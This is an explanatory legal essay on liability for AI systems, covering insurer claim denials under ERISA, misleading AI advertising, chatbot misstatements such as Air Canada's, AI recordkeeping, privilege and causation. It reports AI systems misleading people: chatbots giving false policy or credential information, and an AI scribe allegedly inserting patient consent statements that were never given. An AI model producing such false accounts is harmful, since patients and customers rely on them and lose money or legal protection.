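### When a plan administrator is a fiduciary

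The fiduciary claim against Cigna arises under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most benefit plans offered by private employers. Under ERISA, a company is a fiduciary to the extent it has discretion over how a plan is run. An administrator that decides whether treatment is medically necessary uses discretion, whereas a contractor that only enters codes or prints letters does not. Cigna did not dispute that it was a fiduciary.

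A vendor that sells a claims system will usually fall outside the definition of a fiduciary, because the administrator chooses whether to follow the system's output. This is true even if the vendor's design determines most results in practice.

An ERISA fiduciary must act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan's members, and must follow the plan's documents. A member who sues over a denial can claim the benefit she was owed. Suppose an administrator wrongly refuses a $3,000 scan, the patient's cancer spreads, and she loses $200,000 in earnings. If she wins a claim for benefits, she receives $3,000, perhaps with interest and lawyers' fees. She cannot recover her lost earnings or punitive damages on that claim, and ERISA usually blocks a state lawsuit that would allow them. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that Congress meant ERISA's remedies to be exclusive, as a compromise between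 protecting employees and encouraging employers to offer plans. The compromise also gives administrators less reason to avoid wrongful denials.

ERISA separately allows "appropriate equitable relief". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this includes an injunction ordering Cigna to change how it handles claims. An injunction could protect thousands of future patients, but it would not pay for anyone's past treatment. The court also listed *surcharge*, a payment for losses that a fiduciary's breach caused. Surcharge could in principle exceed the unpaid benefit, but some other federal courts have interpreted it narrowly.

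### Laws that require a human decision

California already required a qualified professional to decide whether care was medically necessary when Cigna allegedly denied claims in seconds. The state legislature still passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The act repeats that software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires the software to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, forbids it to rely only on group data, and allows regulators to inspect it.

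The additions suggest that legislators thought the older statute was incomplete because it specified who had to decide but placed no conditions on the software they used. The rule about group data matches the allegation that nH Predict assessed patients by what similar patients had needed.

Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, which still allows denials to which a human reviewer adds very little. Texas goes further and forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

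None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. A doctor who confirms 300 proposed denials an hour spends 12 seconds on each, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as judgment. State laws also do not reach every patient:

| Type of coverage | Does a state human-review law apply? | What a patient can usually recover |
|---|---|---|
| Policy she bought herself | Yes | The benefit, and in many states damages for bad faith |
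| Employer plan that buys insurance | Probably, on the reasoning in the Cigna case | The benefit or equitable relief |
| Employer plan that pays claims itself | No | The benefit or equitable relief |
| Medicare Advantage | Probably not, on the reasoning in the UnitedHealth case | Coverage through appeals; contract damages are undecided |

State law applies differently to the two kinds of employer plan because ERISA preserves state insurance laws but does not let states treat a self-funded plan as an insurer. The judge in the Cigna case held that California's older rule regulates insurance, since it limits the terms insurers and their customers can agree to. Employees rarely know which kind of plan they have, because a company like Cigna may run both and issue similar cards. Most Americans with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, so whether a person must decide their claims depends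 on ERISA and the wording of the plan.

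## Claims about AI and false statements by chatbots

The claims against UnitedHealth and Cigna survived partly because the insurers' own documents had promised that medical staff would make the decisions. A firm can mislead people in a similar way when it advertises its AI. For example, an adviser that advertises a model it doesn't have has misled people even if its advice is good. Regulators usually pursue this kind of misleading advertising. A different wrong occurs when the AI itself gives a customer false information. An airline can be liable for what its chatbot tells a passenger, even if it never advertised the chatbot. These claims usually come from customers, who sue in negligence.

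### What a firm may claim about its AI

Under American consumer protection law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect her choice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A firm that publishes an accuracy figure and tests it only afterwards has therefore broken the rule, even if the figure proves correct.

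The SEC's Marketing Rule similarly forbids registered advisers to publish advertisements that contain an untrue statement of material fact. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two advisers over AI washing. Delphia had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC found that Delphia lacked the AI capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted the findings. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) lists charges under section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, which an adviser can violate through negligence alone.

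The SEC brought further cases in 2025 over claims made to investors. In January it found that Presto Automation, which sold voice software to drive-through restaurants, had claimed to eliminate human order-taking when most orders still needed human help. In April it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, when contract workers were entering them by hand.

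DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A January 2025 order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. Because the FTC charged deception, it did not have to decide whether software can practice law. That question complicates Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI.

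A claim can also mislead because the firm tested its product on the wrong kind of text. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, although independent testing found it only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model only on academic writing. Student essays and company blog posts differ enough that a detector's accuracy on one is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other.

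The evidence a firm needs depends on what it wants to claim:

| Claim | Evidence to hold before publishing it |
|---|---|
| "AI chooses your investments" | A dated description of the model in use, and examples of trades it selected |
| "As good as a lawyer" | Lawyers' grades for its work and for human work on the same tasks, given without knowing which is which |
| "98 percent accurate" | Results on the kind of material customers will submit, and the version tested |
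| "No staff needed" | Logs of how often staff stepped in |

### What an honest error rate must define

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' charts and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products and gave it patient data in real time. The Texas attorney general investigated and called the company's figures "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied this. The two sides settled in 2024, so no court determined the true rate.

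In an earlier announcement, from August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) said that its software had written more than a million summaries. The subheading gave a hallucination rate of "<.001", and the text gave a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%". These are the same number, since 0.001 is 0.1 percent. The later claim of less than 1 per 100,000, or 0.001 percent, is a hundred times lower. For a million summaries, the earlier rate allows up to 1,000 severe errors and the later one up to 10. It is unclear from the figures alone whether the software improved a hundredfold or someone added a percent sign to a proportion.

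**The denominator.** Suppose a vendor checks 10,000 summaries, ten for each of 1,000 patients, and each summary has 20 sentences. Reviewers find 100 errors, ten of them severe, and no patient is affected by more than one. The vendor could truthfully publish any of these rates:

| Errors divided by | All errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10% | 1% |
| Summaries | 1% | 0.1% |
| Sentences | 0.05% | 0.005% |

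The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest. A hospital would probably care most about the rate per patient. Pieces' million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or 14 summaries each, so 1,000 severe errors could have affected as many as one patient in 72. The announcement also contrasted its rate with studies finding serious errors in up to 10 percent of patients' medical records. A record contains many documents, so the rate per summary would be lower than the rate per record even if the software and the doctors made serious errors equally often per document.

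A count of hallucinations in a clinical summary would include an invented penicillin allergy but not the omission of a real one, which could be more dangerous. A vendor that reports only severe errors must define "severe". Bednarczyk and thirteen co-authors (2026) adapted an engineering method for this purpose. It rates each kind of error by how often it occurs, how much harm it could do and how easily someone would notice it. The last rating matters because a doctor will spot a pregnancy attributed to an 80-year-old man but may accept a plausible wrong dose.

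In its announcement, Pieces described human supervision as part of the system, so readers need to know whether the rate was measured before or after people corrected the drafts. Pieces also quoted a hospital executive who cited the low percentage of edits made by clinicians. Edits are a poor measure of errors because a busy doctor who misses a mistake won't correct it.

To support a claim that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 per 100,000 summaries, with 95 percent confidence, reviewers would need to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that would take 25 people working full time for a year. A vendor could use software to check the summaries, but would then have to measure how many errors the software misses.

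A more modest claim would be easier to defend, such as, "In March, two doctors from outside the company reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen summaries from version 4, before any correction. They found no error that could have changed treatment. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000."

The settlement requires Pieces to disclose some of this information. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that for five years, if Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients. Pieces can avoid explaining a metric if an independent auditor's findings support the claim. This alternative is weaker because a hospital that sees only the auditor's approval cannot tell whether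 the rate is per patient or per sentence.

Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024). The company said it was developing a way to classify hallucinations by risk, which the industry lacked. That supports leniency, because a vendor that fears a penalty for an imperfect metric may publish nothing. But leniency should not extend to leaving a metric undefined, because hospitals then cannot compare it with a competitor's.

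### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto for his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He applied in less than a week, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that he later sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still did not pay him.

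Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. He had to prove the usual elements of negligence, and also that the airline's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading and that he reasonably relied on it (Sookman, 2024).

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

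In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the two fares, plus C$161.14 in interest and fees.

The decision is weaker authority on generative AI than its fame suggests. An airline spokesperson told National Magazine, for its article *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the chatbot predated generative AI. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman suggests the airline could have tried to show that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully, and so was not negligent even though the answer was wrong. The tribunal therefore did not decide how much testing is enough.

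### When a chatbot's words count as the firm's

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement reaches a similar conclusion in principle. A claim for negligent misstatement generally requires a statement that a person or company made, authorized or adopted. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court will probably attribute a chatbot's answers to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as having made the statement. Slaughter and May adds that a court should look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot, rather than in the answer itself.

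Deceit is harder to prove, because someone must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about its truth. That person need not have read the chatbot's particular answer. If managers knew that a product had a defect but instructed a sales chatbot to deny that it had any, they could hardly defend themselves by saying that software chose the words.

Courts elsewhere have begun to rule on generative systems. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from falsely claiming that two of the clinic's doctors were specialists. As of June, the judgment was not yet final (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The case resembles Pennsylvania's complaint about a chatbot with a false medical license, except that the German clinic's chatbot made false claims about real doctors. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots*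 (2026) considers the ruling consistent with *Moffatt*. But the German claimant relied on unfair competition law and sought an injunction, so the case is closer to a regulator's deception case than to Moffatt's claim for damages.

China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's lawsuit against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot had told him about a university campus that did not exist, insisted that it was right, and promised him ¥100,000 if it was wrong. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court found the provider had taken reasonable care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and warning users about errors. The user had also shown no actual harm, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. The law firm Gowling WLG says neither side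 appealed.

In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument because each overview was "a self-contained statement" that gave no sign of being unreliable, Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal. The ruling does not fit a distinction that might reconcile the decisions above, namely that a firm is responsible for what its chatbot says about the firm's own business but not for every answer from a general chatbot.

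The value of a warning is therefore uncertain. In England, a provider that clearly labels answers as AI-generated and says that it has not reviewed them is less likely to be responsible for them, although it may still imply that it has tested the tool. A general warning should protect the provider of a general-purpose chatbot more than it protects an airline, because an airline that invites passengers to ask its chatbot about refunds should expect them to believe the answers. A specific warning, such as "this chatbot cannot confirm refund rules", would be fairer, and having the chatbot quote the policy page word for word would be better still.

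The firm's advertising can also affect its liability for the chatbot's answers. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that the scope of a chatbot provider's duty will depend heavily on what the provider said the chatbot could do. A bank that calls its chatbot "your mortgage expert" could therefore face a claim that it took responsibility for mortgage advice.

Before launching a chatbot, a firm should have evidence that it tested the answers. Air Canada never offered such evidence. An airline could collect 200 real questions about refunds, have staff write the correct answers from its policy, compare the chatbot's replies with them and fix the failures. It should include questions that assume something false, such as "How do I claim the discount after my flight?", and repeat the test whenever the policy or the model changes.

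### How enforcement depends on who governs

Moffatt pursued his C$650.88 for more than a year. Few customers would do the same, so enforcement depends largely on whether public officials act and how they view AI.

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies, including DoNotPay and Rytr, in a campaign called Operation AI Comply. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews from very little input. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the review feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake ones. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented.

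One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, then became chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were then the only members of the five-seat commission.

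The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* makes the case for restraint. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies misleading marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a buyer will use its product to break the law. The commissioners found none of these in the complaint, which did not allege that anyone had published a false review. They added that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

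The comparison with pencils is weak because a pencil does not compose the review, and its maker keeps no record of what customers write. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, far more than an honest customer would need. Fake reviews are also hard to trace to the tool that wrote them, so an agency that waits for proof that they were published may rarely be able to act. But the commissioners were right that the complaint left out an important step, and the ban covered honest users too. An order limiting reviews per account could have prevented most of the abuse while restricting honest users less.

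The reversal is also narrow. The FTC had not accused Rytr of exaggerating what its AI could do or of misinforming its own customers. In the same order, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about the capabilities of generative AI, and cited DoNotPay as an example. It had brought the Workado case under Ferguson. Judging by these decisions, its policy is to tolerate tools that others might misuse and to punish false claims about what a tool can do.

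State attorneys general can act even when the FTC does not. The Republican attorney general of Texas brought the Pieces case under a general law on deceptive trade practices, and the Democratic attorney general of Massachusetts used a similar law to obtain the Earnest settlement. A company that sells nationally therefore cannot rely on the FTC's restraint alone. It may face different demands in different states, which is a drawback of leaving enforcement to the states.

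State enforcement also depends on who holds office. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the Texas attorney general could, on request, rescind the company's settlement as early as a year after it took effect. Because the statutes change less often than the officials who enforce them, a company may have to defend a doubtful claim it made under an earlier administration.

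## Keeping records and protecting confidential information

A firm needs records from the time to defend an old recommendation or an old claim about its AI. But a client or regulator can use the same records to reconstruct what went wrong, and a thief can use them to learn clients' secrets. Finance has the most detailed rules on which records to keep, but doctors and lawyers face the same conflict.

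### What advisers and brokers must keep

SEC Rule 204-2 lists the specific records investment advisers must keep, including written communications about advice, client money, orders and investment performance. Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep every communication "relating to its business as such", including internal memos. Advisers must keep most records for five years, and brokers must keep communications for three.

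Neither rule mentions AI. Suppose an employee meets a client by video, and an AI notetaker saves a transcript and a summary that nobody sends to anyone. The employee prompts a language model to draft a recommendation, rejects the first draft and emails the second to the client. An AI agent then places the order.

| Item | Adviser (Rule 204-2) | Broker (Rule 17a-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, emailed to the client | Clearly required | Clearly required |
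| Agent activity log | Order details clearly required; the rest arguable | Order details clearly required, under companion Rule 17a-3; the rest arguable |
| Meeting transcript | Arguable | Arguable |
| AI summary | Arguable | Arguable |
| Prompt | Probably not required | Arguable |
| Rejected draft | Probably not required | Arguable |

**Transcripts and summaries.** Kumayama, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue in *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* that an AI-generated meeting summary that stays inside the meeting software is probably not a communication, because nobody has sent or received it. An employee who emails the summary to a client must keep it. The law firm Cooley replies that communications are only one item on the list of records that investment advisers must keep. Advisers must also document their annual compliance review, for example. If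 a new adviser's compliance chief conducts the whole review on one call, the transcript may be the only record of it. A large adviser with a written report could probably delete the transcript of a similar call. Stark & Stark's *AI Transcripts and Investment Advisers* recommends keeping transcripts in their original form, with notes of any errors.

**Prompts and drafts.** *AI Prompts and Responses* (Diamond and Sheridan) gives arguments for and against treating brokers' prompts as communications that they must keep. A prompt resembles a search query or a spreadsheet command, which few people would call a communication. But a prompt typed into a public chatbot goes to an outside company whose staff may read it, and it can show how an employee reached a decision. In the paper's example, a compliance officer asks ChatGPT to write a supervisory procedure, the result omits key elements, and he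 cannot show FINRA what he asked for. A broker could argue that it need not keep such a prompt because compliance is not its "business as such", but in February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar argument about text messages in *SEC v. Arete*. For advisers, a Law360 article (2026) treats keeping prompts and earlier drafts as optional, but more worthwhile when the use is risky.

**Agent logs.** For each order, an adviser must keep a memorandum that identifies who recommended the trade and who placed it. If only the AI agent's log contains those details, the adviser must keep that part of the log. A log that names only the software may not be enough, so the adviser should also record which employee authorized the agent to trade.

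FINRA has asked the SEC whether AI output counts as a record, according to Smarsh, a company that sells archiving software. The SEC has not issued formal guidance. Brian Daly, the SEC official who proposed AI agents for fund documents, acknowledged in the same speech that the agency had not clarified which electronic communications the advisers' rule covers (Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI*).

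Cooley warns that keeping every transcript until the SEC answers is risky, because an examiner can use a transcript against a firm even if the firm had no duty to keep it. But deleting a required transcript may break the rule. Cooley advises firms to decide in advance whether to keep transcripts of each type of meeting, and to consider banning notetakers from some meetings, such as calls with lawyers.

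### Fines without proof of harm

From fiscal 2022 to early fiscal 2025, the SEC brought 95 actions against firms that had failed to keep *off-channel* messages, which are business messages sent through personal texts, chat apps or private email. The penalties totaled $2.3 billion (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), an average of about $24 million per action. Only $71 million of the total dates from fiscal 2025 (FindKnowDo's *SEC FY25 Enforcement Results Reflect Shift in Priorities*). Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* gives a lower total of more than $1.1 billion, which matches what 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC in September 2022 alone.

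The SEC's current leadership, which opposes the campaign, says the cases identified "no direct investor harm". The fines are therefore strong evidence that regulators can enforce a recordkeeping duty without identifying a victim, but weaker evidence that nobody was harmed, because the missing messages might have shown whether a broker misled someone.

The penalties were still large for the offense, averaging close to the $25 million penalty that the AXA Rosenberg companies paid for hiding their coding error.

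### The industry's request for a safe harbor

On May 1, 2026, two trade associations, the Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute, asked the SEC to change its recordkeeping rule for investment advisers. In *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), they complain of a "near strict liability standard", under which an adviser breaks the rule when a message is missing, even if the adviser tried hard to keep it. They want a safe harbor for advisers whose policies are reasonably designed to retain the required records. They also want the rule to focus on records of advice, client interactions and transactions, and to account for privacy risks, which they say AI increases by generating more data.

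The associations cite Qatalyst Partners, which had issued work phones, monitored messages and trained its staff. The SEC still charged the firm in September 2024, but imposed no penalty because it had reported itself. The case supports the associations' complaint about strict liability better than their complaint about disproportionate fines.

A safe harbor makes sense for text messages, because a firm cannot easily see what employees send from their own phones. The argument is weaker for AI tools that the firm buys, since the firm can choose tools that log prompts and outputs automatically. If the SEC adopts a safe harbor, it could require automatic logging for approved AI tools and still excuse a firm whose employee secretly used an unapproved one.

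The SEC has taken only a first step. Its agenda of July 7, 2026, included amendments to Rule 204-2 and a clarification of "business as such" in Rule 17a-4, both planned for October, according to Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda*. Sidley notes that the SEC has never defined that phrase, which dates from 1961, and that the SEC labels both changes deregulatory. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, had made a request similar to the May letter in October 2025, so the agenda was not simply a reply to that letter. SIFMA later sent data on the cost of keeping too much, but its *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) says the data came from "small informal surveys". As of November 18, the SEC's list of rulemakings showed proposals on several other agenda items but none on either recordkeeping rule, so firms must still comply with the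 existing rules.

### Keeping client data safe

Under the SEC's Regulation S-P, advisers and brokers must also have written policies with administrative, technical and physical safeguards for customer information. The Law360 article says advisers should not trust public AI tools with client data. It also says they should forbid vendors from training models on that data, even with names removed, because the information could later reach people who have no right to it.

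An employee who wants help explaining a portfolio could give the model the client's age range, holdings and goals without her name or account number. If the task requires her full file, the employee should use a tool whose contract bars training on the data and limits who can see it.

AI also gives firms a reason to keep data longer. InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026) reports that records advisers once deleted after five years have become valuable as material for AI systems. A client may get better advice from a system that knows her history, but keeping her records longer also gives hackers more time to steal them.

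### When software writes the doctor's notes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The doctor signs the note and becomes responsible for its contents. Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) quotes an executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, who says physicians bear the primary legal risk because they "sign the record and make the clinical decision".

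An AI scribe can get a drug's name wrong, leave out a symptom or add something nobody said. Suppose a patient says she stopped taking a blood thinner last month, but the draft note lists it among her current drugs. If her doctor signs the note without noticing the error, a surgeon may later delay an operation because of a drug she no longer takes. The recording would reveal the mistake, but many patients would prefer the clinic to delete it. After that, the only evidence of what the patient said may be the faulty note and people's memories.

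A proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, alleges a more troubling error. Jose Saucedo says he discovered from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his July 2025 appointment. According to KPBS (2025), he alleges that the AI scribe, made by Abridge, automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened. If he is right, the software falsely documented the consent that would protect the clinic, and a doctor who signed such a note vouched for a false statement.

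California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. Its penal code allows $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax's report on the case, and a patient need not prove any actual loss. A clinic that unlawfully recorded 10,000 visits could therefore owe $50 million even if every note was accurate. Many other states require only one participant's consent, so a doctor who records her own consultations there runs less risk.

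Sharp declined to comment on the suit. On April 8, 2026, patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California health systems that used Abridge (TechTarget). The claims have since spread beyond medicine. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July, a Florida plaintiff alleges that an AI notetaker secretly intercepted her video calls (Holland & Knight, 2026). Competing products join the call as a visible participant, but she says Granola does not. An adviser who uses a notetaker with clients could face the same complaint.

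The Doctors Company advises physicians to get informed consent, let patients decline, and check each note for accuracy and completeness. A doctor should ask before recording starts and enter the patient's answer herself. A consent statement that the software adds to every note does not show that a particular patient consented.

### Whether a chatbot conversation is privileged

Two separate rules matter when a lawyer puts client information into a chatbot. The duty of confidentiality forbids a lawyer to reveal almost anything about a client's matter without permission. Attorney-client privilege is a narrower rule of evidence that prevents an opponent or prosecutor from obtaining confidential communications between lawyer and client about legal advice. A lawyer who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot may breach confidentiality even if nobody ever seeks the file in court.

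Clients can also lose the privilege by using a chatbot themselves. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense after he received a grand jury subpoena. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner said he had made the documents in order to talk to his lawyers, and had later shared the contents with them.

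Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that the government could read them. The judge gave three reasons why they were not privileged:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
- His lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, it might have counted as their agent.

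Heppner also relied on the *work product* doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that Heppner had typed information from his lawyers into Claude and so given up any privilege in it. By that reasoning, Graciela Dela Torre lost the privilege in her lawyer's letter when she uploaded it to ChatGPT.

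Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask what would happen to a defendant who used an AI translator. Their example shows a weakness in Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy. A client who needs a human interpreter to talk to her lawyer keeps the privilege, and it would be harsh if she lost it by using software instead. Rakoff's first reason is stronger, because Heppner had asked Claude for its own analysis.

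A federal court in Michigan had reached a different result a week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. It treated the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff without a lawyer as work product and refused to make the plaintiff hand it over. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* compares the two decisions and defends Rakoff's. The decisions are partly compatible, because someone without a lawyer has to prepare her own case, and the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. But Rakoff also disagreed with an earlier civil decision that had protected documents a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Judges could therefore disagree about whether to protect this material when a person has a lawyer but consults a chatbot alone.

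Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that *Heppner* did not decide whether a lawyer's own use of AI is protected, or whether a private tool would change the result. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning also applies to some business tools that let employees ask legal questions. A company can reduce the risk by having its lawyers direct the work in writing and by choosing a vendor that promises confidentiality. Lawyers should warn clients at the first meeting not to discuss the case with a chatbot unless their lawyer has told them to.

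### When a firm must preserve AI logs

A log that no SEC rule covers may still be evidence in a lawsuit. In American federal courts, a party must preserve relevant information once it reasonably expects litigation, which can be well before anyone sues. If data is lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to assume the lost data was unfavorable to the party only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

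Suppose an adviser's AI tool deletes its logs after 30 days. It drafts a recommendation on February 10, and on March 1 the client writes that she has lost her savings and hired a lawyer. The adviser has until March 12 to stop the deletion. It should save:

- the prompt, the model's answer and any documents the model retrieved;
- the model's version and standing instructions;
- the employee's edits and approval.

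A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so running the prompt again is a poor substitute for a saved record. If the vendor holds the logs, the adviser needs a contract that lets it obtain copies and stop the vendor from deleting them.

Preservation can also affect people outside the dispute. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. The order stayed in force until September. A January 2026 ruling in the same litigation, which Rakoff quotes, found that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclose and that the platform "retains in the normal course of its business".

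A firm can limit this exposure by setting short deletion periods before any dispute arises. It might keep whatever reached the client and the record of who approved it for the full five years, but delete raw audio soon after someone has corrected the notes. With short periods, however, some victims will discover the harm only after the records are gone. AXA Rosenberg's clients learned of its coding error about three years after the programmers made it. A firm that deleted its logs every 30 days would have had almost no record of the error left to show them.

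## Proving a claim and dividing the loss

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to help its radiologists read chest scans. The software clears a scan that shows a small lung tumor, and the radiologist reports the scan as normal. Fourteen months later another doctor finds the tumor, which has spread. The patient puts her loss at $800,000. To recover it, she must find out what went wrong, show that someone fell below the standard of care, prove that this caused her loss, and find a defendant who can pay.

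### Finding the error and who was careless

The patient may not know that the hospital used software at all. Her lawyer should ask for the scan, the software's output, its version and its settings. An independent radiologist can then judge whether the tumor was visible. Even if it was, several different errors could explain the result:

| What went wrong | Who may be at fault | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
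| The model often misses tumors of this kind | Developer or vendor | Test results by type of tumor; complaints from other hospitals |
| The hospital set the alert threshold too high | Hospital | Settings log; the vendor's instructions |
| Part of the scan never reached the software | Hospital or vendor | Transfer log |
| The tumor was plain, but the radiologist relied on the all-clear | Radiologist | The scan; his notes; how long he looked at it |
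| The software and the radiologist both performed as well as anyone could expect | Possibly nobody | Published error rates for the software and for radiologists |

An error does not prove negligence. Software that finds 95 percent of tumors will miss one in 20 even when it works as its developer promised.

To show that the radiologist was careless, the patient needs another radiologist's opinion, just as she would have before AI. To assess whether the hospital was careless, Mandagere lists questions from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement: which system the hospital deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A hospital with a non-delegable duty may be liable even if it did all this well.

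The developer is harder to fault, because nobody wrote the rule that caused the software to miss the tumor. The Taskforce expects courts to examine the training data and the testing instead. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the error hard to predict. The patient's best evidence would be the developer's test results. If they showed that the software missed half of all tumors hidden behind a rib, and the developer did not warn hospitals, she would have a strong case.

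### Proving that the error caused the harm

Under the "but for" test, the patient must show that she would probably have avoided her loss if the defendant had been careful. If she blames the developer, this means showing both that the radiologist would have acted on a correct warning and that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

Many claims that have nothing to do with AI fail on the second question. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42 percent to 25 percent. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Many American states would compensate the lost chance itself. If the full loss were $800,000, a 17-point reduction in the chance of survival might be worth $136,000.

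AI can sometimes make causation easier to prove. A radiologist can't reread a scan as if he had never seen it, but an expert can run the same scan through the software again with a different setting. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that simulations comparing different inputs or guardrails may help to prove causation. The expert should use the original version of the software and the patient's own scan. If a better product finds 90 percent of tumors, its chance of finding hers was probably lower, because the first product's failure to find it suggests that it was harder than average to find.

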